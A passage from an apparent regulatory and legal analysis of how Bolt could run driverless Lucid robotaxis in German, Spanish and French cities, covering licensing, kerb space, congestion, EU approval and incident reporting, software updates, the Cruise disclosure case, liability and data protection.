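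A simple remedy would be to have staff at the base confirm each booking. If 500 cars each made 40 trips a day, staff would have 20,000 bookings to confirm. At ten seconds each, this would take 56 hours of work a day, or about three people on duty throughout a 20-hour day, which is a small cost for a fleet of this size. But the confirmations would add little to the service, and a court might find that someone who clicks to confirm 360 bookings an hour is not really handling them.

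The return duty would matter most when business is slow, because cars would have to drive empty to the base even if the software predicted new passengers nearby. At busy times, the software could give each car its next booking before the current passenger got out, so no car would have to go back. Driverless cars would follow the rule more consistently than drivers do, and their records would make any breach easy to prove.

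A licence holder's base must be a real place of business. Taxi Times reported that a Berlin court backed LABO when it revoked the licences of a hire-car firm that had ten cars but no offices or reserved parking spaces. Bolt would need a base in each city where it holds licences, which weakens the case for a single control room in Tallinn. Authorities may also look more closely at new applications from around Berlin. Taxi heute's *Mietwagengenehmigungen* reports that prosecutors are investigating suspected bribery over hire-car licences in the neighbouring district of Teltow-Fläming, and that a taxi association wants coordinated checks nationwide.

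### What a German city can do about numbers and prices

Hire cars have no quota, so regulating their prices is the city's strongest tool. Since the 2021 reform, the licensing authority has been able to set minimum fares for them. The city in the Bavarian case wanted the firm's data partly to help decide whether to set such fares.

Minimum fares would hurt a robotaxi company more than an ordinary hire-car company. If a taxi charges €20 for a trip and the city sets the minimum for hire cars at €18, a driverless car that could make the trip profitably for €12 would still have to charge €18. Bolt would keep the extra €6 on each trip, but it could not use low prices to win the passengers it needs to fill a large fleet.

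In *Novellierung des Personenbeförderungsgesetzes* (2024), an entry in parliament's lobbying register, Bolt's German company calls for an end to the return duty and minimum fares, and for fair competition between taxis and hire cars. The taxi trade answers that taxis accept official fares and must carry everyone, so they need some protection from competitors who can choose their passengers. This argument is fair for human-driven services, and it becomes stronger if robotaxis serve only streets that are easy to drive.

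A court applying EU law may settle how Germany distinguishes taxis from hire cars before parliament does. *PBefG-Novelle* (taxi heute) reports that a taxi association wants a reform soon because the two are hard to tell apart in daily life and a court could overturn the distinction. The Bavarian court did not decide whether the German rules comply with EU law, because it held that the firm could not rely on the freedom of establishment. Bolt would be in a better position to raise the question because it is an Estonian company setting up in Germany.

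To launch, Bolt should apply for an exception rather than sue. Section 2 of the PBefG lets the authority depart from the Act's rules for up to five years to try out a new type or means of transport, if this does not conflict with public transport interests. Munich could use this to exempt 50 or even 500 driverless cars from the booking and return rules, and attach conditions to the exemption. Section 2 also lets the authority license an unusual service under the category it most resembles. Neither provision gives Bolt a right to a licence, and when the exception expired, Bolt would depend on parliament having changed the law.

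Even the application is old-fashioned. Bitkom (2026) says that companies still apply for taxi and hire-car licences almost entirely on paper.

### Madrid and Barcelona

Spain limits the number of hire-car licences. Each licence, known as a VTC, covers one car with a driver. National law sets a ratio of one VTC licence for every 30 taxi licences, which regional governments apply when companies ask for new ones. At that ratio, a region with 15,000 taxis has room for 500 hire cars in total. Madrid has roughly that many taxis but already has several thousand hire cars, because companies obtained many licences while the limit was not in force.

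In 2018 Barcelona's metropolitan authority tried to go further by requiring hire-car companies to obtain a second, local licence for trips within the urban area and applying the one-to-30 ratio to those licences too. Companies challenged both rules, and the Catalan high court referred the case to the Court of Justice.

In Case C-50/21, decided on 8 June 2023, the Court accepted that a city may require its own licence, provided that the criteria are objective and known in advance and that the city does not repeat checks the national authority has already made. It rejected the ratio. Protecting taxi drivers' income is an economic aim, which cannot justify restricting the freedom of establishment. Managing traffic and public space or protecting the environment can justify a restriction, but the authorities had not shown that the ratio was a suitable way to achieve those aims.

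The judgment leaves room for quotas, although some in the industry read it as ending them. A city that measured how many extra cars its streets could take, and set its limit accordingly, would have a much better chance in court. Within weeks of the judgment, the Spanish government changed the law to declare taxis a service of public interest and to make air quality, traffic and the use of public space grounds for deciding on hire-car licences. Companies and authorities have been arguing in court since then about how much of the old ratio still applies.

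Bolt could therefore apply for 500 new licences in Madrid and litigate if the region refused, but the outcome would be too uncertain to plan a launch around. Buying or working with a company that already holds licences is quicker. Avomo, which received one of Spain's first robotaxi test authorisations, belongs to a fleet operator whose usual business is hire cars. If such a partner kept the licences, however, it would be the legal operator, and Bolt would give up part of its plan to own and run the cars itself.

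A VTC licence is for a car with a driver, so it could cover a Lucid with a qualified employee at the wheel. To run the car without a driver, Bolt would need a new category of licence or an express exception. In Barcelona, even licensing cars with drivers would be hard. The city has about 10,500 taxis, and the old ratio of one hire car per 30 taxis would allow only 350 hire cars, fewer than Bolt's 500.

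Spain has to write a permanent law for driverless operation anyway, so it could settle the passenger licence in the same text. It would have to decide whether driverless cars count towards the VTC limit, and taxi drivers and hire-car companies will both want to influence that decision.

### Paris

France's licence for hire cars with drivers (*voitures de transport avec chauffeur*, or VTC) sets no quota on cars but does not allow a company to run them without drivers. The company must enter itself in a national register of VTC operators and renew its registration every five years. Bolt could register 500 electric Lucids if it insured them and they met the rules for VTC cars. Each driver needs a professional card, which requires an examination. In Paris, the prefect of police issues the card.

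French hire cars also have a return duty, but it is less strict than the German one. If a car has no further booking after a trip, it may go to the operator's premises or to any permitted parking place off the road. Bolt could rent spaces in underground car parks across Paris to keep its cars near their next passengers.

The lack of a driver is a more basic obstacle. The rules require a person to hold the card, complete the training and carry out many of the daily duties, and they were not written for a remote supervisor in a control room. Switching to taxis would not solve this, because the prefect limits their number and the holder of a new taxi licence must normally operate it personally.

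Bolt's other option is the French system for automated road transport, which suits services ordered by a public authority better than private ones. For example, Île-de-France Mobilités, the public body that organises transport in the Paris region, could order 50 driverless cars to take people home from suburban stations at night. But if Bolt's app offered trips anywhere in central Paris at prices Bolt sets, a court could see it as a hire-car service without the required drivers.

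Bolt might start a driverless service in the Paris suburbs sooner than in the centre, where most of the ride-hailing revenue is. In the suburbs, it would also have a public customer with its own views on fares and operating hours.

### What cities control without issuing a licence

The city owns or manages much of what the cars need, including kerb space, even where a state or national office grants the licence. A fleet of 500 cars that makes 20,000 trips a day would stop 40,000 times, since each trip has one stop to pick up and one to set down. At one minute per stop, an average of 33 cars would be standing at the kerb during a 20-hour day, and perhaps twice as many in the evening peak.

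Bolt will need legal stopping places near stations, hotels and theatres, because it could hardly program its cars to stop briefly in a cycle lane, as human drivers often do when they find no space. The city decides whether to replace parking spaces with them. The city could also keep robotaxis out of narrow streets by giving them pick-up points around the corner, which would help traffic but be harder for passengers with luggage or a walking stick.

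City access rules can favour taxi licences over hire-car licences. An electric Lucid will usually meet low-emission zone requirements, but in many cities taxis may use bus lanes and some restricted streets that are closed to hire cars. In Paris and Madrid, this gives taxis an advantage in heavy traffic. Bolt should check these rules before it defines the ODD, because permission to use bus lanes is of little use if the car has not been tested in them.

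Setting up depots may take longer than getting licences. At an assumed 25 square metres per car, including lanes for manoeuvring, 500 cars need 12,500 square metres, nearly two football pitches. If each car drives 300 km a day and uses 17 kWh per 100 km, the fleet needs about 25,500 kWh a day. Charging it all within eight quiet hours would require a grid connection of at least 3.2 megawatts. The grid company provides the connection, and the city decides on planning permission. Neighbours may object to a site where hundreds of cars come and go at night. Several small depots would reduce driving without passengers, but each would need its own permissions.

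Fire brigades and the police need instructions for stopping and opening a car, and a way to close a street to the whole fleet at once after a fire or a burst water main. Local crews will trust the operator's plans more after they have practised with a real car, and a city that has seen its fire brigade practise will find it easier to support the service.

Accessibility rules depend on the licence category. For taxis and pooled services in Germany, the PBefG sets a guideline that 5% of vehicles be accessible in companies with 20 or more vehicles, or 25 cars in a fleet of 500. The guideline does not apply to hire cars. The government has sent parliament a review of the guideline, *Evaluation des Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Personenbeförderungsrechts* (Reuter, Magdolen and colleagues, 2026), so the rule could change before Bolt applies. Some passengers will need more than a ramp. Taxi drivers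 also fold wheelchairs, fasten belts and guide blind passengers to the door, so Bolt would need staff nearby or a partner for such trips.

The PBefG requires transport companies to give a national access point their prices, service area, real-time data on the availability and use of their cars, and the fares passengers paid. Sole traders, including many independent drivers, are exempt, but Bolt would not be. Licensing authorities can use the data to check compliance with the return duty and minimum fares, and cities receive it in anonymised form for traffic planning. A city will probably want more data than the law requires, such as where cars stop, how far they drive empty and how often they block traffic. It could ask for this in return for kerb space.

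### What cities say they want

On 4 December 2026 the European Commission published the results of a call to cities under its Autonomous Drive Ambition Cities (ADACities) initiative. City-led partnerships submitted 39 expressions of interest, according to the Commission's *European cities set out ambitions for autonomous mobility under ADACities*. Some partnerships have already run automated passenger services, while others are still preparing routes and tests.

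Notably for Bolt, many of the cities think these cars should complement public transport, and that accessibility, fares and reliable connections matter as much as the technology. When it launched the initiative, the European Commission stressed trips to and from stations and areas on the edge of cities.

The partnerships named several obstacles. Some vehicles are not ready for the conditions they would run in. National approval procedures differ, which causes problems near borders. Cities also need workable arrangements with transport operators and do not know how to pay for a service once test funding runs out.

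Bolt could help with the last of these, because it wants to buy the cars itself. But a private company earns most where many people want short trips, usually in the centre, while the cities want cars in areas with few buses and few passengers. A city could offer Bolt access to the centre on condition that it also serves the suburbs at a set fare. Bolt would then have to work out whether it would earn enough in the centre to cover any losses in the suburbs.

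These fleets would also be far smaller than Bolt's. Participating cities are to aim for fleets of 100 or more automated vehicles by 2030, including shuttles, according to ERTICO, a partnership for intelligent transport. If all 39 partnerships ran exactly 100, the total would be 3,900 vehicles from all manufacturers, compared with Bolt's planned 25,000 Lucids. No euro-for-euro subsidy is on offer, and the next step is a Horizon Europe research call, open until 16 February 2027, which consortia can enter even if they did not answer the first one.

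### Will robotaxis add traffic?

Cities mainly fear that cheap robotaxis will worsen congestion and draw people away from public transport, and Clean Cities Campaign's *Whose streets?* warns that they could do both. The group wants cities to limit robotaxis where public transport is good, especially in city centres, and to charge them for using the roads, with the highest charges for empty cars. It also argues that a robotaxi may be safer than the same car with a human driver but no safer than having fewer cars, which companies tend not to mention.

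No European city has had enough robotaxis to measure their effect on congestion, so the best evidence comes from ride-hailing with human drivers. *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?* (Erhardt, Roy and colleagues, 2019) examines San Francisco between 2010 and 2016, when Uber and Lyft grew from almost nothing. Time lost to congestion on weekdays rose by 62%, compared with 22% in a model of the same city without the two companies. The 22% figure is an estimate, and San Francisco has weaker public transport than Munich or Madrid, so a European city should not expect the same percentages. The increase is still worrying, because a car without a driver costs less to send around empty.

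*Urban Mobility System Upgrade* (2015), an International Transport Forum study, simulated replacing all car and bus trips in Lisbon with trips in self-driving cars. The distance driven rose by 6% when passengers shared rides and the metro kept running, but by 89% when they rode one after another and there was no metro. The model assumed that everybody switched, which no real city will see soon, but the results suggest that sharing and a strong metro matter more than who or what drives the car.

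Operators reply that a good service lets people give up their own cars, avoids the driving people do to find parking, and brings passengers to stations they would otherwise not use. In its entry in the German lobbying register, Bolt calls taxis and hire cars indispensable to the shift towards cleaner transport. Its Helsinki partners also want the planned pilot to bring passengers to the railways.

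How much traffic robotaxis add depends on how passengers would otherwise have travelled. Suppose each of the 20,000 daily trips is 5 km long and requires another 2.5 km of empty driving. The fleet then drives 150,000 km a day. If every passenger would have driven alone in a private car, the robotaxis replace 100,000 km of driving and increase traffic by 50,000 km. If half would have taken the metro or walked, the increase is 100,000 km. To add no traffic, Bolt would need to carry an average of 1.5 people per trip who would otherwise have driven alone. It would therefore have to pool strangers on many trips, but a German hire-car licence does not let it sell separate seats.

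The operators' case is therefore plausible for suburban stations and late evenings but weak for the centre at rush hour. Agora Verkehrswende (2026), a German think tank, argues that automated transport will not serve the public good without deliberate policy. A charge on empty kilometres would be a sensible start, because it would encourage Bolt to pool passengers and keep its cars close to demand. The German return duty does the opposite by requiring empty cars to drive across the city. German cities would probably need new legislation to introduce such a charge, and Bolt would have a stronger case for abolishing the return duty if it offered to pay it.

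## Keeping the approvals once the service runs

An approval covers the car Lucid described in its application, driving in the conditions Lucid listed. After launch, Lucid must keep showing that this description is true, and much of the evidence will come from Bolt. If the evidence is missing or bad, authorities can stop new registrations, order a recall or suspend the driverless service.

Because Lucid is based outside the EU, it must appoint a representative there to deal with the approval authority. It must also appoint a representative, who may be the same one, to deal with the market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check vehicles already on sale.

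### What Lucid must report, and when

The European Commission set three reporting duties in Regulation 2022/1426, all of which fall on the manufacturer.

| Report | What it covers | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Collisions with the ADS switched on in which someone needs medical help, an airbag opens or the damage exceeds a threshold | Without delay | Approval authorities, market surveillance authorities and the Commission |
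| Short-term report | Problems that Lucid must remedy, such as serious collisions, driving outside the ODD or failing to reach a minimal risk condition | One month | The same bodies |
| Periodic report | All of these, plus lost connections, cyber incidents, misuse by passengers, repair problems and tampering | Every year | The authority that granted the approval, which shares it with the others |

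Lucid must make the first report no matter who was at fault. If a human driver runs a red light and hits a robotaxi, and a passenger needs a doctor, Lucid must still report the crash. The regulation does not specify how many hours "without delay" allows or how much damage meets the threshold, so Lucid should ask its approval authority for both figures in writing.

If a collision of this kind happened once in 100,000 hours of driving, and each car drove ten hours a day, Lucid would send about one notification a week with 1,500 cars. With 25,000 cars, it would send two or three a day and would need a permanent team to send them.

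Bolt's control room will usually know about a crash before Lucid does. Their contract should therefore give Bolt a deadline, perhaps an hour, for passing the first facts to Lucid. Lucid must also give Bolt the technical means to share vehicle data with the authorities directly.

In its yearly report, Lucid must show that the cars perform on the road as they did in the evidence it submitted for the original safety case, with figures per hour or per kilometre. If Lucid based the safety case on one request for remote help every five hours and the cars actually make one every two hours, it will have to explain the difference.

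The authority can also check at any time whether Lucid still follows its safety management system. If it finds major failings that Lucid does not address immediately, it must withdraw the certificate for that system, and it may then withdraw the approval of the ADS too. Lucid can also lose the ADS approval if it lets the three-year certificate expire, so it should apply for renewal well in advance.

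### One software update, from small fix to new permit

Suppose Bolt's cars in Madrid recognise cargo bikes too late, and Nvidia retrains the software to fix this. Before Lucid sends the new version to the fleet, it must follow UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), which governs software updates. The EU has added this regulation to its requirements for whole-vehicle approval (EUR-Lex). An authority audits the manufacturer's update process and certifies it for up to three years.

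For every update, Lucid must record the purpose, the systems affected and the cars that will receive it. According to Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, it must also consider whether entries in the approval file need changing, whether the old test results still cover the car, and whether any changed function affects the approval. If the update affects none of these, Lucid can release it once its own tests are complete. An update that only makes the wording on the passenger screen clearer could normally be released this way.

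The cargo bike correction is harder to classify. Retraining a large neural network to recognise one thing better can make it worse at another, and nobody can tell by reading the code whether the earlier test results for pedestrians still hold. Lucid would have to repeat many simulations and probably some track tests. It would also have to tell the approval authority about any change to the details in the approval file.

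The authority then has three options under Regulation 2018/858 (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2024). If no test needs repeating, it issues a *revision*, which only updates the file. If further tests are needed or the certificate itself changes, it issues an *extension*. If the change is too large for an extension, Lucid must apply for a new approval. The authority must issue a revision or extension "without delay", but the regulation sets no number of days for its assessment.

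Suppose Nvidia also uses the same release to raise the top speed from 50 to 70 km/h and add a new district of Munich. The certificate lists the top speed and the ODD, so Lucid would need an extension. The national permits may have to change as well.

| Change in the update | EU approval | National permission |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer wording on the passenger screen | None, if it affects no approved system | Normally none |
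| Better recognition of cargo bikes | Revision or extension, depending on the tests | In Germany, KBA's consent to the modified version |
| Top speed of 70 km/h | Extension with new tests | In Germany, a change to KBA's permit and possibly a new look at the approved streets |
| New district of Munich | Extension, if the approval does not already cover the location | A larger approved operating area |

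Lucid would do better to release the cargo bike correction separately. If it bundled the three changes, this safety improvement would have to wait for a decision about streets in another country.

Sometimes even a separate release will take too long. If the cars are dangerous near cargo bikes, Lucid must act immediately, but the correction may still need an extension of the approval. Bolt can reduce the danger the same day by lowering speeds, avoiding certain streets or stopping the service. Lucid should agree on an emergency procedure with its approval authority before the launch, because the regulations do not describe a faster process for urgent corrections.

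Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, pointed out that updating a registered car can involve national registration law as well as type approval, and called for countries to harmonise these laws. The Commission's ADS rules let a manufacturer obtain a separate approval for software meant for registered cars. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) describes a plan to add a similar option to 13 UN regulations, including those on steering and braking. In Germany, where each car's registration certificate lists its approvals, a new approval could require new paperwork for the whole fleet.

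The rules also require the car to have enough battery charge to finish installing an update and, if the installation fails, to restore the old version or reach a safe state. Lucid must be able to tell Bolt beforehand what will change and how long the installation will take. Bolt should try each version on a few cars first, since a bad update could otherwise stop the service in every city at once.

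### Checks on production

The approval authority also checks that the cars Lucid builds still match the approved design. EU rules require these checks at least once every three years, unless the rules for a particular part set another interval. The authority examines samples of cars and their certificates of conformity, and it may inspect the software.

If the cars no longer match the approved type, the authority must either make Lucid correct its production or withdraw the approval. The ADS rules require the manufacturer to notify the authority of changes to individual sensors, so Lucid could cause such a mismatch by changing camera supplier without reporting it.

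### A serious crash in Munich

Suppose the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, has approved the vehicle type, and Bolt runs the cars in Munich and Madrid. A robotaxi in Munich then hits a cyclist, who needs hospital treatment.

| When | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| First minutes | Bolt | Calls the emergency services, keeps the car stopped and secures the recordings |
| Without delay | Lucid | Notifies the approval and market surveillance authorities and the Commission |
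| First days | KBA and the authority for the operating area | Decide whether to restrict or suspend driverless operation in Germany |
| Within one month | Lucid | Reports on the cause and the remedy |
| After an evaluation | The German market surveillance authority | Can require a correction and, if necessary, ban registrations or order a recall in Germany |
| One month after Germany notifies the others | Other EU countries | Must take similar measures if nobody has objected |
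| After an objection | The Commission | Consults the countries and companies, then decides for the whole EU |

Suspending a national permit is the quickest way to stop the service, but a German suspension does not apply in Madrid. Spain's traffic authority would have to issue its own. It could do so within hours, and probably would if Lucid could not rule out a fault that every car shares.

The EU procedure for recalls and bans is slower. Germany must send the other countries details of the defect, the risk and the companies' arguments. The procedure therefore works better for a defect that engineers have already identified than in the first days after a crash, when the cause is still uncertain.

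If KBA concluded that RDW should never have granted the type approval, KBA could refuse to recognise it and notify RDW, the other authorities and the Commission. RDW would then have one month to withdraw the approval or object. If it objected, the Commission would decide. A withdrawal stops new cars from being registered under the approval, but the authorities would still need a recall or another restriction to deal with the cars already in Munich and Madrid.

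Owners do not pay for a correction found justified under the EU procedure, so Lucid would pay to repair Bolt's cars. When the Commission itself decides on measures, it can also fine the responsible company up to €30,000 per defective vehicle. The maximum would be €45 million for one year's quota of 1,500 cars and €750 million for 25,000 cars. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and whether the company acted in good faith, and it cannot add its fine to a national penalty for the same breach.

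### What incomplete disclosure cost Cruise

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its California permits in 2023 over a crash in San Francisco. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but struck her and stopped. It then misclassified the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres under the car.

Cruise met the state's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department later said it had seen video only up to the first stop and had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired found that Cruise's staff had tried to play the whole recording to regulators, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not pointed out the dragging.

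On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped running its driverless cars across the United States, and it later recalled 950 of them to change the software. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed about a quarter of its staff.

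The fines were small by comparison. Cruise paid $112,500 to settle with California's utilities commission and $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency, and it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. Cruise never recovered its position after the crash, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. The crash was one reason, and General Motors also cited growing competition and the cost of expanding.

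EU law also requires countries to penalise a company that withholds data which could lead to a recall. If a company withheld data that would have made the authority refuse an approval, that approval becomes invalid. After a crash, Lucid and Bolt should send the complete recording with a written description of everything the car did, including in the seconds after the impact.

### Who pays the injured cyclist

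EU law requires every car to have liability insurance, and an injured person can claim directly from the insurer. A 2021 amendment set the minimum cover for injuries at €6.45 million per accident or €1.3 million per victim, amounts that the EU adjusts for inflation.

In Germany, a car's keeper is liable for injuries the car causes in operation, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. As keeper, Bolt would be liable even if it proved that the software failed. Only force majeure, an extraordinary outside event that nobody could have prevented, removes this liability entirely, though an injured cyclist who was partly at fault may receive less compensation.

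When a car was driving itself, the Road Traffic Act limits the keeper's liability to €10 million per accident for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage, twice the usual amounts. Bolt should therefore insure for more than the EU minimum, and it must also insure the technical supervisor. The limits don't apply if a victim proves that Bolt was negligent.

In Spain, by contrast, the law on traffic accidents makes the driver liable first, which suits robotaxis poorly. A permanent Spanish law on driverless cars will have to set out who is liable in the driver's place.

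### The new product liability rules

The cyclist can also claim from the companies that made the car. The new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, so it will cover nearly every Lucid that Bolt buys for this service. Claimants must prove a defect, their damage and that the defect caused the damage, but not negligence.

The directive expressly treats software as a product. If the defect lies in the software, Lucid would be liable as manufacturer of the car and Nvidia as manufacturer of a component. Because Lucid is outside the EU, its importer and its authorised representative can also be liable. The cyclist can demand the full amount from any of the liable companies.

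Under the new rules, manufacturers remain liable for defects caused by later updates, or by the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as the updates are under their control. Previously, they could argue that the product had no defect when they sold it. Bolt could also count as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the software outside Lucid's control. Bolt therefore has a good reason to do its European tuning within Lucid's approval process, with a record of who changed what.

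A cyclist is unlikely to find a fault in Nvidia's code, so the directive eases the burden of proof. A court can order the companies to disclose evidence and presume a defect if they refuse. It can also presume a defect if the car broke a mandatory safety rule, or if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Companies may worry that a frank incident report will help the claimant, but a missing report could hurt them more, both in court and with the authorities.

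### Dividing a claim of €1 million

In practice, Bolt's insurer would probably pay the cyclist first and then try to recover the money from whoever caused the crash.

| Cause of the crash | Who would probably bear the cost |
|---|---|
| Bolt skipped a required brake check | Bolt and its insurer |
| The brakes left the factory with a defect | Lucid, which may recover from its supplier |
| The software failed to recognise the cyclist | Lucid and Nvidia, as their contract provides |
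| Bolt delayed a safety update that Lucid had released | Mostly Bolt and its insurer |
| Another driver pushed the robotaxi into the cyclist | Mostly the other driver's insurer |

Many crashes will have more than one cause. Suppose the software recognised the cyclist late and Bolt had ignored a warning about a dirty camera. If a court put 70% of the responsibility on the software and 30% on Bolt, Bolt's insurer would pay €1 million and recover €700,000 from Lucid. If Nvidia's contract with Lucid limited Nvidia's share to €200,000, Lucid would have to cover the remaining €500,000.

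Such a limit binds only the companies that signed it. The cyclist could still claim the full amount from Nvidia, which would then seek the rest from Lucid. The directive does not cover Bolt's own losses, such as the damaged car and weeks without fares, so Bolt needs a contract that covers them. With one software version across the fleet, lost fares after a suspension could easily exceed the cost of the crash.

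### Cameras inside and outside the car

A robotaxi films the people it passes and may also film its passengers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to these recordings, including those from the first data-collection drives in Madrid, when people in them are identifiable. A log of times and positions is also personal data if Bolt can match it with a booking.

The companies must first settle who decides why and how they use the recordings. Bolt needs the recordings to run the service, Lucid needs them to report incidents, and Nvidia needs them to improve its software. If Nvidia trains on the footage for its own purposes, it cannot act merely as Bolt's contractor and needs its own legal basis for that use. Sending recordings to the United States requires further safeguards, such as the Commission's standard contract terms.

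Large-scale filming of public streets also requires a written assessment of the privacy risks beforehand. Bolt would have to explain how long it keeps footage, who can watch it and whether the software blurs faces and number plates. If serious risks remained, it would have to consult the data protection authority before filming. A notice on the car and a fuller one online could tell passers-by who is filming and how to ask for their data.

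Recording inside the cabin needs more restraint. Under the Commission's ADS rules, the cabin cameras provided for remote operators need not record continuously or pick up sound. Bolt could show operators live pictures only when a passenger calls or the car detects an emergency, and store them only after an incident. Recording every trip in case someone damages a seat would be much harder to justify.

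Accident investigators want data kept, while the GDPR requires companies to delete what they no longer need. Bolt can satisfy both with a short standard storage period and an automatic hold after any crash or complaint. The ADS rules also separate types of data by requiring that the crash data investigators read from the separate event recorder not identify the vehicle, its user or its owner. This restriction doesn't apply to the car's own log.

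If someone steals recordings, Bolt must normally tell the data protection authority within 72 hours. For the most serious breaches of the GDPR, the authority can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also restrict or ban the use of the data. The cars cannot drive without their cameras, so a broad enough ban would stop the service even if every transport permit were still valid.
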